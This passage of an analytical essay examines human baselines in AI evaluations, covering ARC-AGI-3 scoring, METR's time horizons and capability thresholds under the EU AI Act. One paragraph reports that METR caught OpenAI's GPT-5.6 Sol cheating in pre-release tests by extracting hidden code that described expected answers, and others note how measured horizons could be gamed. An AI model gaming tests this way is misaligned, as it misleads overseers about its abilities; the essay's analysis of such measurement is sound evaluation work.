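All three companies used some version of the VCT, but each left out information readers need. Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals for Gemini 2.5 Pro's score but no expert scores. OpenAI and Anthropic gave the expert scores without confidence intervals. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores to Google DeepMind's chart, Gemini 2.5 Pro outscored the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. One of those comparisons was uneven, as they acknowledge, because the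 experts took the select-all version of the VCT and the model took an easier version with one correct answer per question.

The same choice of format hid an improvement between two OpenAI models. In the easier version, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%, but in the select-all version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. A company that relied on the easier version could have concluded that virology skills had not advanced and that o3 needed no more safeguards than o1.

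Seven of the criteria were not met in any of the three reports. In particular, no company stated concretely which results would have changed its conclusion about its model's abilities. Anthropic came closest by publishing a threshold for each test, but it did not explain how it would combine results above and below those thresholds into a decision.

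## Disputed human baselines in ARC-AGI and METR's time horizons

Weak human baselines are common well beyond virology. Romero and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Wei and colleagues, which called for more rigour and transparency in human baselines. Common faults included small or convenience samples, different questions for people and models, and results with no estimate of uncertainty. Romero and colleagues add that a human baseline loses most of its use once researchers replace a saturated test with a harder one, because nobody knows how the same people would do on the new one.

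The ARC Prize Foundation and METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, have put unusual effort into their human baselines. The foundation pays members of the public to try the puzzles it sets for AI models, and METR times professionals on software tasks. Both publish enough detail for outsiders to dispute the baselines.

### Who played ARC-AGI

The AI researcher François Chollet began the ARC-AGI series of tests in 2019. The puzzles are meant to be solvable by ordinary people without training, but hard for a system that relies on recalling what it has seen. In the first two versions, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. The paper *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that people take about 30 seconds on a typical puzzle in version 1 and 300 seconds in version 2. For version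 2, released in March 2025, the foundation tested more than 400 untrained people to make sure that people could solve every puzzle.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small video games with several levels each. Players get no instructions and have to work out the controls and the goal. ARC Prize tested 414 candidate games on 486 members of the public at a centre in San Francisco. Participants received $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they solved. They had one attempt at each game, with a prompt to stop after 20 minutes and a hard limit of 30. On average, they got through about nine games.

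Models and people therefore both play this kind of game for the first time, which avoids one of the faults that Wei and colleagues identified in their review. The participants are still a convenience sample, since people willing to travel to a test centre in San Francisco for about $130 are not representative of adults in general. Two exclusions also raise the human results. ARC Prize dropped the sessions of participants who rushed through many games and abandoned the hard ones, apparently to collect bonuses. It also counted an attempt only if the player took more than 30 actions, so someone who gave up after 20 does not appear as a failure.

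### What "humans can solve 100%" means

ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of its ten testers finished every level. It therefore reports that humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that somebody solved each one. That claim would still be true if only two in ten testers had finished each game, but the average tester would then have solved 20% of the games. Six or more people solved many of the games, so the real average is probably much higher, but the paper does not seem to give it.

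Some hard games can also pass the rule by luck. With ten testers, a game that only one person in five can finish has a 62% chance of passing, and one that only one in ten can finish has a 26% chance. Even on easier games, few people would get a perfect result. Someone with an independent 60% chance of solving each game would solve all nine in a session about once in 100 sessions. Likewise, the 100% for version 2 describes the puzzles and doesn't show that any of the 400 people solved them all.

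Comparisons between people and models can easily confuse completion rates with scores that also depend on efficiency. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of the series, compares the 12.58% scored by the best AI system in a 2025 preview of version 3 with the results of more than 1,200 human players, who completed over 3,900 games, most of them successfully. The human result counts games, while the AI score also depends on how many actions the system took, so a person who won every game but used many actions could also have scored badly.

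### The human inside the score

In version 3, human performance is part of the scoring formula. For each level, ARC Prize ranks the people who finished it by how many actions they took and uses the middle person's count as the baseline. If four or five people finished, the baseline is the third-lowest count. A model's score on the level is (h/a)², where h is the baseline and a is the number of actions the model took. If the baseline is 10 actions, a model that takes 10 gets full marks, one that takes 20 gets 25%, and one that takes 100 gets 1%.

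The ratio h/a is capped at 1.15 so that one lucky shortcut cannot dominate the result. Later levels count for more because the first ones serve as a tutorial. In a game with five levels, the fifth has five times the weight of the first. A model that matches the baseline on the first four levels and takes twice as many actions as the baseline on the fifth scores 75% for the game. If it never finishes the fifth, it scores 67%.

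Each level's baseline comes from the middle finisher, who is better than the middle tester because people who failed the level are excluded. If four of ten testers finish a level, the third best of the ten sets the baseline, and the median tester would have scored zero. A score of 100% is therefore a stricter standard than average human performance, especially on the hardest levels, where the fewest people finish. ARC Prize says this baseline resists outliers and reflects "strong but representative human efficiency".

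The baselines are also noisy because so few people finished each level. Squaring magnifies the noise, so a baseline that is 10% too high raises a model's score on that level by up to 21%. These errors should partly cancel out across the several hundred levels of the private test.

*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that squaring also penalizes a model heavily for exploring, while thinking carries no penalty. A model could spend hours simulating possible moves between actions without lowering its score, whereas a person has about 20 minutes. ARC Prize counts actions to give people and machines a common unit and to penalize trial and error. It squares the ratio because a model that took twice as many actions as a person would otherwise get half marks, which ARC Prize considers too generous. It also plots each model's cost beside its score, which partly answers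 the complaint that thinking isn't penalized, though cost doesn't affect the score.

To save money, ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times the number of actions humans needed on a level, and it calls the effect on scores negligible. That is true for a single level, where a model that slow could earn at most 4%. But a model has to finish each level to reach the next. Suppose a model needed six times the human count on the first of five levels and then matched people on the other four. It would score 94% without the limit, but zero if the limit ends the whole game, as ARC Prize's wording suggests.

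*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* also argues that results on the test depend on perception rather than planning. People see a coloured picture, while a model may have to read it as a grid of 4,096 numbers. If the paper is right, a low score might be weak evidence of poor reasoning. ARC Prize had already rejected this explanation because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% on one game by itself and 97.1% with a harness (software that manages what a model sees and does) built at Duke University. ARC Prize concluded that the model could perceive the game. I don't find this decisive, because the Duke harness lets the model write code that retrieves and transforms earlier frames, which might be the help a model with poor perception needs.

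### The 2026 scores, with and without help

On its official leaderboard, ARC Prize gives every model the same short instructions and no tools. It aims to measure the model's intelligence, not the ingenuity of people who prepared it for these particular games. Its human testers were also unprepared. The effect of preparation varies greatly between games. The Duke harness raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on one game but left it at 0% on another. A separate community leaderboard accepts harnesses, but its scores are self-reported.

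In the eight months after the launch, models' scores rose from almost nothing to near or at the human baseline. The November figures come from two posts by Mowshowitz (2026), *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (which quotes ARC Prize) and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

| Model | Date | Test setup | Score on version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | Standard | 0.5% |
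| Gemini 3.1 Pro | March 2026 | Standard | 0.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | Standard | 0.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | Standard | 79% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | Standard | 70.3% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | Adapted for OpenAI's models | 100% |

A model could score 70.3% by finishing every level with about 19% more actions than the baseline, or by matching the baseline on most levels and failing the rest. That score may be higher than the average tester's. A tester who matched the baseline in six games out of ten and completed no levels in the other four would score 60%.

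People and models also differ in how much they have practised. ARC Prize noticed that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the correct colour for each number when solving version 2 puzzles, although nobody had told it the code, and took this as strong evidence that the model had trained on a lot of ARC data. ARC Prize therefore made the private games in version 3 unlike the public ones, and it never reports scores on the public games. Outside researchers mostly have to use the public games. *Schema* (2026), a paper on a method for exploring unknown environments, used the 25 public games because ARC Prize does not release the private ones for general academic use.

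### Human time as a unit of difficulty

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) defines METR's measure, a model's time horizon, as the length of task that the model completes with a 50% success rate. A task's length is how long it takes skilled people. A model with a two-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that takes a professional two hours, though the model itself usually finishes much faster.

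The original set had 170 tasks. The shortest took people a few seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a script. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation took nine minutes, and speeding up a program that tests trading strategies took eight hours. METR ran each model about eight times on each task and fitted a curve to the results:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, h is the model's horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. Kwa and colleagues found that the task length at which models succeed 80% of the time was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon. If it is five times shorter, β is about 0.86. With that β, a model with a two-hour horizon has an 88% chance of completing a 12-minute task, 80% for a 24-minute task and 36% for a four-hour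 task.

"Half the time" is an average across tasks, and a model's success rate can vary widely from one task to another. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page with its running results, reports that on tasks close to GPT-5's horizon of about two and a quarter hours, the model succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A regulator who worries about one task would learn more from testing that task than from the time horizon.

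### Recruitment, failures and averages

METR's contractors work in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. They have about five years of experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. METR recorded their screens and paid bonuses for success and for beating other contractors' times. METR's own staff did the tasks that take seconds. The first paper used more than 800 attempts and 2,529 hours of work.

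These people are a convenience sample of a small elite. Romero and colleagues like the idea of using time as a common scale but criticize the sample as very specific. METR does not claim to rank models among all programmers. In a later list of limitations published by METR (2026), one of the paper's main authors concedes that the best engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster than METR's contractors.

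On the longer tasks, only 286 of 558 attempts succeeded. Kwa and colleagues ignored the failures when they calculated how long a task takes, which makes tasks look shorter than they are. They argue that many contractors failed for reasons that do not apply to a model, such as boredom or the wrong expertise, and that the pay scheme rewarded people for giving up early. Suppose two of four people finish a task, in two and four hours, and the others give up after eight. METR would rate the task at 2.8 hours. Counting each failure as eight hours, the least those people would have needed, gives 4.8 hours. Longer task ratings would also raise the models' horizons, so excluding failures probably understates what models can do.

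METR averages the times of successful attempts with a geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of n values. If two people take one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is 2.5. In their STREAM standard, McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to justify an unusual summary of human results. Kwa and colleagues justify METR's choice on the grounds that the geometric mean predicts models' success better, because a few people take very long. METR estimates that the ordinary average would have increased its task-length estimates by about 25%.

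If METR scored its contractors as it scores models, counting their failures, their time horizon would be about 90 minutes, although it paid them for up to eight hours per task. OpenAI's o3, with a horizon of 110 minutes, would already have exceeded that in 2025. Kwa and colleagues consider the human figure artificially low because of how the contractors were paid.

*Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, a forum discussion, calculates what a model's time horizon would be if the contractors' success rates were taken at face value. It defines the horizon as the task length at which the model's success rate falls to the human rate. Claude Opus 4.5 had nearly caught up with the contractors, so the two rates barely cross, which produces the absurd figure in the title. If well-motivated people would have done twice as well on the longest tasks, the same model's horizon is 35.9 minutes.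 A legal trigger that compared success rates directly would depend almost entirely on how well the human sample was paid.

### Contractors and maintainers

METR's contractors see each task for the first time, which is unusual in professional work. To find out how much this matters, Kwa and colleagues timed both contractors and the staff who maintain the code on real issues from one of METR's own software projects. They report that contractors took 5 to 18 times longer, based on four issues.

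| Issue | Maintainer | Contractor | Times as long | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing file error | 5 minutes | 81 minutes | 16 | 76 minutes |
| Change to a statistical procedure | 20 minutes | 113 minutes | 6 | 93 minutes |
| Half of a two-part issue | 5 minutes | 69 minutes | 14 | 64 minutes |
| Comments in ten files | 5 minutes | 93 minutes | 19 | 88 minutes |

Suppose a model has an eight-hour horizon measured on contractors. If maintainers are always 5 to 18 times faster, its horizon measured on maintainers is only 27 to 96 minutes. If that horizon doubled every four months, it would take another 9 to 17 months to reach eight hours. A law that referred to "a day's work for a skilled engineer" would therefore give very different results depending on whether the engineer was a contractor or a maintainer.

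The extra time in the table's last column is similar in all four cases, at 64 to 93 minutes, although the ratios vary widely. Another reading is therefore that contractors need about 80 minutes to get to know an unfamiliar project, however long the work itself takes. In that case, a task that takes a contractor eight hours would take a maintainer about six hours and 40 minutes, and the choice of engineer would hardly matter for long tasks. Four issues are too few to decide between these readings, and a contractor's solution to one of them was not good enough to use. I would want this experiment repeated on tasks that take maintainers a full day before anyone wrote a number of hours into law.

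Models did about as well on these issues as the contractors' times predicted, but worse than the maintainers' times predicted. No model managed to add the comments to ten files in 30 attempts, although a maintainer needed less than five minutes. The contractors' times are therefore the better guide to how difficult a task will be for a model, which is what METR wanted. A company deciding whether a model could replace its staff would care more about the maintainers' times.

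### The 2026 revisions

METR changed its measurements several times in 2026. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its task set from 170 to 228 tasks. Measured time horizons for two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, and GPT-5's rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, although the models themselves had not changed. The estimated doubling time for horizons since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The new set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14, but METR had timed people on only five of the 31 and used estimates for the others.

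In March METR corrected a statistical mistake that had inflated its estimates of recent models' time horizons by up to a quarter. In a note on modelling choices, METR (2026) then recalculated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, the leading model in its measurements at the time, under other assumptions that seemed reasonable.

| Method | Opus 4.6's 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| METR's standard method | 11 hours 59 minutes |
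| Correcting for noise in human times | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Only tasks that are not public | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Both changes | 5 hours 20 minutes |

Only the first method would have set off a trigger at eight hours. METR stresses that the correction for noise is very uncertain. It estimates that 80% of individual human times fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of its own guesses within a factor of four. The estimated lengths of the longest tasks are probably too high, because a task is more likely to rank among the longest if its length was overestimated.

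Under the standard method, failing easy tasks can also lengthen a model's time horizon. When METR changed Opus 4.6's results to count every task under 15 minutes as a success, the model's horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. The fitted curve has only two parameters, so a few failures on easy tasks flatten it and raise the estimated success rate on hard ones. A company could therefore lengthen its model's horizon by making the model slightly worse. METR found that forcing all models to share one slope predicted new results better.

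METR's published intervals already allow for much of this uncertainty. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12-hour figure literally but still regards the model as a large advance on its predecessor. Errors in the task times affect all models in similar ways, so the trend is much more reliable than any single horizon.

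In May METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. The next month, METR (2026) reported that in tests before the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it had caught the model cheating more often than any public model it had tested in the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that described the expected answer. The model's time horizon depended heavily on how METR counted such runs, so a rule based on horizons would have to specify in advance how to count them. Counting a cheating run as a failure makes a model look weaker, even though finding a hidden answer takes skill and may itself be worrying.

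### Tasks longer than a day

METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that time horizons double roughly every 3.6 months. The human times for the added tasks are estimates, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026).

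Direct measurement would be expensive, because four people on each of 30 week-long tasks would need 4,800 hours, nearly twice as many as METR used for its whole first paper, even if nobody failed. Long tasks were already scarce in 2025. *How to game the METR plot*, a forum critique, points out that the leading models' time horizons rose from one hour to four that year, a range in which METR then had only 14 tasks. With so few tasks, a company that happened to train its model on similar problems could raise the model's measured time horizon a lot.

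METR also lists as a limitation that its tasks are self-contained, while most projects that take months involve colleagues and a manager. It leaves open whether a model with a three-year horizon would need the feedback that an employee gets over three years. The November update included some work that requires judgement, and models did much worse on it. METR staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

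The relationship between how long a task takes humans and how hard it is for models may also change as tasks get longer. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. They found that among tasks of two to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for models. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. They see no reason to assume a steady relationship beyond 30 hours, where METR's data ended. A threshold of 40 hours might be almost as easy to reach as one of 20 hours, or far harder.

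Time horizons depend on the kind of work. Compared with software tasks, METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require using a computer by sight, so a model with an eight-hour horizon in software might have a horizon of only 5 to 12 minutes on these tasks.

High reliability is even harder to measure. METR estimates that a 99% horizon would require about 300 varied tasks of each length, with almost no errors in the tasks themselves. Even the 80% horizon is disputed. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a forum reanalysis, argues that METR overstates this horizon about tenfold because the figure describes a task of typical difficulty for its length and ignores how much tasks of equal length vary in difficulty. METR's March note suggests the figure may instead be too low, since alternative curves raise it by up to 100%. A law requiring "80% success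 on eight-hour tasks" would need to state whether it meant a typical task or one drawn at random.

### The two baselines as legal triggers

Suppose a law had imposed safety duties on any model that matches the human baseline in ARC-AGI-3. By November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra would have met the condition with the adapted setup but not with the standard one. The higher score seems more relevant to a safety rule, as it did with GPT-4's bar exam, but using it makes the comparison unfair because the human testers had no preparation or tools. The rule would also have no further use once several models reached 100%, unless ARC Prize wrote harder games and recruited new testers.

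A trigger based on time horizons would not run out in the same way. It also wouldn't require the model to outperform anyone, since people only supply the unit of difficulty, so it is closer to a criterion-referenced test than to a percentile. But the estimates are imprecise. Opus 4.6's estimate was 12 hours, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. A duty that applied only once the evidence showed a time horizon above eight hours would therefore not have applied to the model. If the duty instead applied unless the evidence showed that a model was below the threshold, it would have applied to Opus 4.6 even with a threshold of 60 hours.

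Both baselines can also go out of date, but a regulator could freeze METR's more easily, by fixing a list of tasks and their human times. If it kept timing people instead, and engineers became twice as fast with the help of AI, every task's length would halve, and so would every model's horizon. METR threw out most attempts in which contractors used AI tools, though it allowed the tools on seven machine learning tasks. The weakness of a fixed list is that companies would have a strong reason to find out what was on it.

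METR publishes its data and code, so outsiders can check its calculations. Someone who distrusts its contractors' times could substitute other human times and recalculate every horizon, much as Nguyen and Fithian recalculated them with a different curve. A similar check of ARC-AGI-3 would require help from ARC Prize, which holds the private games and chose the people who played them.

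## Human-difficulty scales for European AI regulation

The European Union's AI Act already bases legal duties on what AI models can do. The developer of any "general-purpose" model must meet basic requirements, such as documenting it. If the model also has "high-impact capabilities", the developer must evaluate it, reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers who breach these duties up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

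### Capability in the definitions, size in the numbers

The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", but it doesn't specify how well a model must do a task to count as competent. It defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. This definition is norm-referenced, but the reference population is AI models, so the standard rises whenever the leading models improve.

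The numbers in the Act measure size instead. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 51*, the Commission presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The Commission can also designate a smaller model based on the criteria in *Annex XIII*, which include the number of parameters (adjustable values inside the model) and the size of the training data. A recital suggests that a model with at least a billion parameters and a large amount of training data is general enough for the lower class. *Recital 111* calls for benchmarks and indicators of capability to supplement the compute threshold, but it doesn't name any.

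### The case for compute

Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model. An NVIDIA A100 chip running at full speed performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week (Heim and Koessler, *Training Compute Thresholds*, 2024). About 53,000 of these chips would therefore reach the Act's threshold in a week.

Heim and Koessler consider compute the best available first filter. Models trained with more compute generally make fewer prediction errors and have greater abilities. A developer can estimate a model's training compute before training starts, whereas a test against people requires a trained model. The company that rents out the chips can also check the amount of compute without seeing the model. Training that uses more compute also costs more, so the duties fall mainly on rich companies.

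The known weakness of a compute threshold is that developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after the main training run can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. A model trained with 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the threshold, could then perform like one trained with up to 2 × 10²⁵. They therefore want regulators to use compute to choose which models to examine, and capability tests to help choose which safeguards those models need.

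*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), written for the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's science service, also examined the threshold. It found that the link between training compute and ability had weakened, partly because newer models do more of their computing while answering a question. More efficient training is a reason to lower the threshold, but the study recommended raising it to 10²⁶ because regulators can examine only so many models and the most advanced 10 to 20 matter most. The compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year, a rate that would match a tenfold increase in the threshold in about 20 months. The study also recommended reviewing the threshold twice a year.

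### Grading a model by the difficulty of its tasks

Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) propose a way to measure capability directly in *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, another study in the JRC's collection. Their method is meant to help a regulator tell whether a model is general-purpose. They select four of 14 cognitive abilities: attention and search, comprehension and expression, learning and abstraction, and quantitative and logical reasoning. They acknowledge that another selection would be defensible. Their procedure has five steps.

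1. The tester decides exactly what to test, including any tools such as web search, and excludes models that cannot take instructions.
2. A language model reads each test question and uses written rubrics to rate how much of each ability the question demands. The existing set, called ADeLe (Annotated Demand Levels), has more than 16,000 questions.
3. For each ability, the tester groups the questions by level and drops those that demand more of some other ability. A simple logic puzzle in very difficult language would not count towards logic.
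4. The model's score for an ability is the level at which it gets half of the questions right. If it solves 70% of logic questions at level 3 and 30% at level 4, its score is about 3.5.
5. The tester combines the scores, either by averaging them or by counting how many exceed a threshold.

To relate the levels to human ability, researchers would then give the questions to people. One person in 10 would solve a level 1 question, one in 100 a level 2 question, and one in 1,000 a level 3 question. Burden and colleagues suggest recruiting people through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. A few dozen answers per question would be enough at the lower levels. At level 5, even a random sample of 100,000 people would have a 37% chance of including nobody who could solve a given question. The researchers would therefore extrapolate from easier questions, or give the hardest ones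 to experts to confirm that somebody can solve them.

Such a level does not correspond exactly to a percentile. If one person in 1,000 solves a question, either a few people know the answer or many people each have a tiny chance of getting it right. A model that solves half of such questions would be at about the 99.9th percentile in the first case and could outperform everyone in the second.

Multiple-choice questions cause another problem, because a person who guesses among four options is right a quarter of the time. Unless the wrong options are unusually tempting, a four-option question can't get above about level 0.6, however obscure its subject. Human norming at the higher levels therefore needs open-ended questions or a correction for guessing.

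### What the trial scores imply

Burden and colleagues applied the method to 15 models without the human norming, so the scores below use levels that a language model assigned from the rubrics. In a separate illustration, they did sort questions from six sets of tasks, such as addition and anagrams, by how many people had solved them.

| Model | Arithmetic mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.30 | 2.26 |
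| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 3.68 | 3.64 |
| LLaMA 3.1 405B | 3.73 | 3.70 |
| GPT-4o | 3.90 | 3.84 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 32B | 4.40 | 4.34 |
| o1 | 5.33 | 5.19 |

These models are balanced enough that the choice of average matters little. The harmonic mean penalizes a weak ability more, as it did for GPT-5's uneven profile. The threshold matters much more than the average, with eight of the 15 models passing at 3.5, four at 4.0 and one at 4.5, whichever average the tester uses. The number of abilities that must pass also changes the result for several models near the threshold, and Burden and colleagues suggest requiring about three of the four.

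They describe 4.0 as a setting that captures models people intuitively regard as general-purpose, such as GPT-4o, but by their own figures GPT-4o fails it. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, would fail even at 3.0, although few people would call it a specialized tool.

If level 4 meant questions that one person in 10,000 can solve, it would be an extraordinarily high standard for "competently performing" a task. Burden and colleagues also mention "a human-normed score of 50%" as a possible threshold. If that means questions half of all people can solve, it corresponds to level 0.3, which all 15 models exceed (the weakest has a mean of 0.57). A regulator couldn't choose sensibly between 0.3 and 4.0 until someone had normed the levels against human performance.

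The scores also show that compute can be a misleading measure of ability. Within each family, larger models do better, though the gains shrink at the top. This pattern does not always hold between families, as the DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters nearly matches LLaMA 3.1, which has 405 billion. The smaller model learned from the outputs of a much stronger one, a technique called distillation, so its own training compute is a poor guide to its ability.

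Burden and colleagues estimate training compute as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens (pieces of text). Meta trained LLaMA 3.1 405B on about 15 trillion tokens, which gives 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. The Act would therefore presume that the model has high-impact capabilities, but under a threshold of 4.0 it wouldn't even count as a general-purpose model. The study's chart of ability against compute doesn't show this conflict because its scale ends at around 10²² operations, apparently in error.

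### Legal status and the companion study

The framework has no legal force. It is an external study that presents its authors' own opinions and leaves the thresholds to the authorities. When the Joint Research Centre (2025) published the collection, it said only that it expected the findings to inform policy. The Commission does not appear to have adopted human-difficulty levels since then. It still could, because the Act takes full effect only in 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026.

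*A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025), published by the JRC, does not compare models with people. It combines a model's results on four benchmarks into one score. The method multiplies each result, written as a fraction of 1, by a weight: 3.27 for science (GPQA-diamond), 2.60 for knowledge (MMLU-Pro), 2.30 for mathematics (MATH-level-5) and 1.98 for programming (HumanEval). It then adds the four products and subtracts 5.25.

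The weights come from a statistical method that finds the single dimension along which models differ most. In Hobbhahn and colleagues' example, the threshold is GPT-4o's score of 0.99. A model with equal results on all four benchmarks would need about 61% on each to reach it. This kind of threshold fits the Act's definition better than a human scale does, because the Act compares models with the most advanced ones. But it goes out of date quickly, so they recommend updating the benchmarks and the reference model every six months. A regulator that followed this advice would know which models were close to the most advanced, but not whether the most advanced models had become dangerous.

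### One scale for the whole world

Romero and colleagues, who include two authors of the JRC framework, try to supply the missing human meaning. Their reference population is everyone alive. They define a question's level as

L = −log_B(p)

where p is the share of the world's population that would answer correctly. B is the base, the factor by which that share shrinks at each level. The original ADeLe scales assume a base of 10 for every ability. Romero and colleagues estimate a separate base for each one, by comparing the levels from the rubrics with estimated success rates.

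| Scale | Estimated base | People who succeed at level 3 | At level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume (length of the task) | 32 | 1 in 32,768 | 1 in 1 million |
| Attention | 17.2 | 1 in 5,100 | 1 in 87,500 |
| Original assumption | 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Knowledge | 5.1 | 1 in 133 | 1 in 677 |
| Learning and abstraction | 3.17 | 1 in 32 | 1 in 101 |
| Quantitative reasoning | 1.74 | 1 in 5 | 1 in 9 |
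| Comprehension | 1.6 | 1 in 4 | 1 in 7 |

If these estimates are right, a law that required level 4 in all of the JRC's four abilities would demand attention found in one person in 87,500 but comprehension found in one in seven. Averaging the four scores would have the same problem, because a given level represents a different share of people in each ability. The estimates are rough because some of the fitted lines match the data poorly and the formula ignores each line's starting point, which also affects the exact shares. For understanding other people's minds, the fit implied that higher levels were easier, probably because there were too few hard questions.

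The world's population is an unusual comparison group. It includes babies and people with dementia, and Romero and colleagues acknowledge that this group is easier for AI to match than healthy, educated adults are. A model at the world median might be well below the median of the adults in Google DeepMind's proposed baseline. But using the whole population means no one can pick a convenient country or profession.

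Even this scale is limited by the size of the world's population. With a base of 10, level 10 would mean one person in 10 billion, but fewer than 10 billion people are alive. With a base of 32, the scale exceeds the world's population at level 7.

### Asking a language model about everybody

Nobody has given these questions to a random sample of the world's population. Romero and colleagues used results from much narrower groups. About three quarters of the main sample for ICAR, a test of general reasoning, came from the United States. The UK Biobank test covered British people aged 40 to 69.

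To extrapolate from such a group to the world population, the researchers give a language model a description of the group, the question with its correct answer, and the group's success rate. They then ask it to estimate what share of all people would succeed, taking into account age, schooling, health and how much people forget after leaving school. For example, 19% of 15-year-olds in an international school survey correctly answered a question on walking speed, and the model has to estimate how a 60-year-old farmer or a four-year-old child would do. The researchers reword each request in 27 ways to check that the estimate doesn't depend on the wording.

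The only possible check on the method was to have five language models predict a full sample's known success rates from those of a subgroup, such as one country's pupils. A useful baseline for these predictions is to make no adjustment and assume that the full sample has the same success rates as the subgroup.

| Test and measure | No adjustment | Best language model | Worst language model |
|---|---|---|---|
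| ICAR, average error | 6.8 points | 3.0 points | 4.3 points |
| ICAR, correlation with true rates | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| TIMSS, average error | 12.9 points | 12.1 points | 16.4 points |
| TIMSS, correlation with true rates | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.53 |

On ICAR, all five language models reduced the average error. On the school test TIMSS, three of the five increased it, and the other two reduced it by less than one point. All five also weakened the correlation. The comparison is approximate because the unadjusted figures are averages over countries, while the adjusted figures pool the questions. Still, it gives no reason to prefer the adjusted figures on TIMSS.

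The failures matter particularly for a world scale because most of the world's people live outside the English-speaking countries where the method did better. The adjusted rates had a correlation of about 0.59 with the true ones for a cluster of countries including the United States, England and Australia, but only about 0.02 for a cluster including Singapore, Finland, Egypt and Indonesia. Romero and colleagues attribute the weaker result to cultural distance from the models' training data.

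The language models' worldwide estimates also differ from each other. On ICAR, one model's estimates differed from the sample's actual rates by 17 points on average, and another's by 34. Some difference from the sample is expected, because it was young and mostly American, but the two averages imply that the models' estimates were also at least about 17 points apart on average.

A small estimation error can change the level substantially at the top of the scale. With a base of 10, estimating that 4% of people can solve a question when only 1% can lowers its level from 2 to 1.4. The same three-point error hardly changes the level if the estimate is 53% and the true figure is 50%. This method is therefore least reliable at the levels most relevant to advanced AI.

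### Human ability as a fixed point

The OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly rich countries, uses written descriptions instead of success rates to compare AI with human ability. Its AI Capability Indicators cover nine areas, including language, social interaction, problem solving, vision and robotics. Each area has five levels, from problems that AI has already solved (level 1) to every aspect of the corresponding human ability (level 5). A core group of 30 specialists developed the scales and used expert judgement where no suitable tests existed.

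In ratings finalized in November 2024, OECD experts put the most advanced language models at about level 3 for language and ChatGPT at level 2 for social interaction. Those ratings are now two years old. The first update was due at the beginning of 2026.

The OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* argues that benchmarks without a human comparison soon become obsolete, while human abilities are "relatively fixed over time". The framework should therefore stay useful until AI surpasses the full range of human performance. This is an advantage over the JRC's rolling AI reference model. Average scores on human tests do drift, but only over decades.

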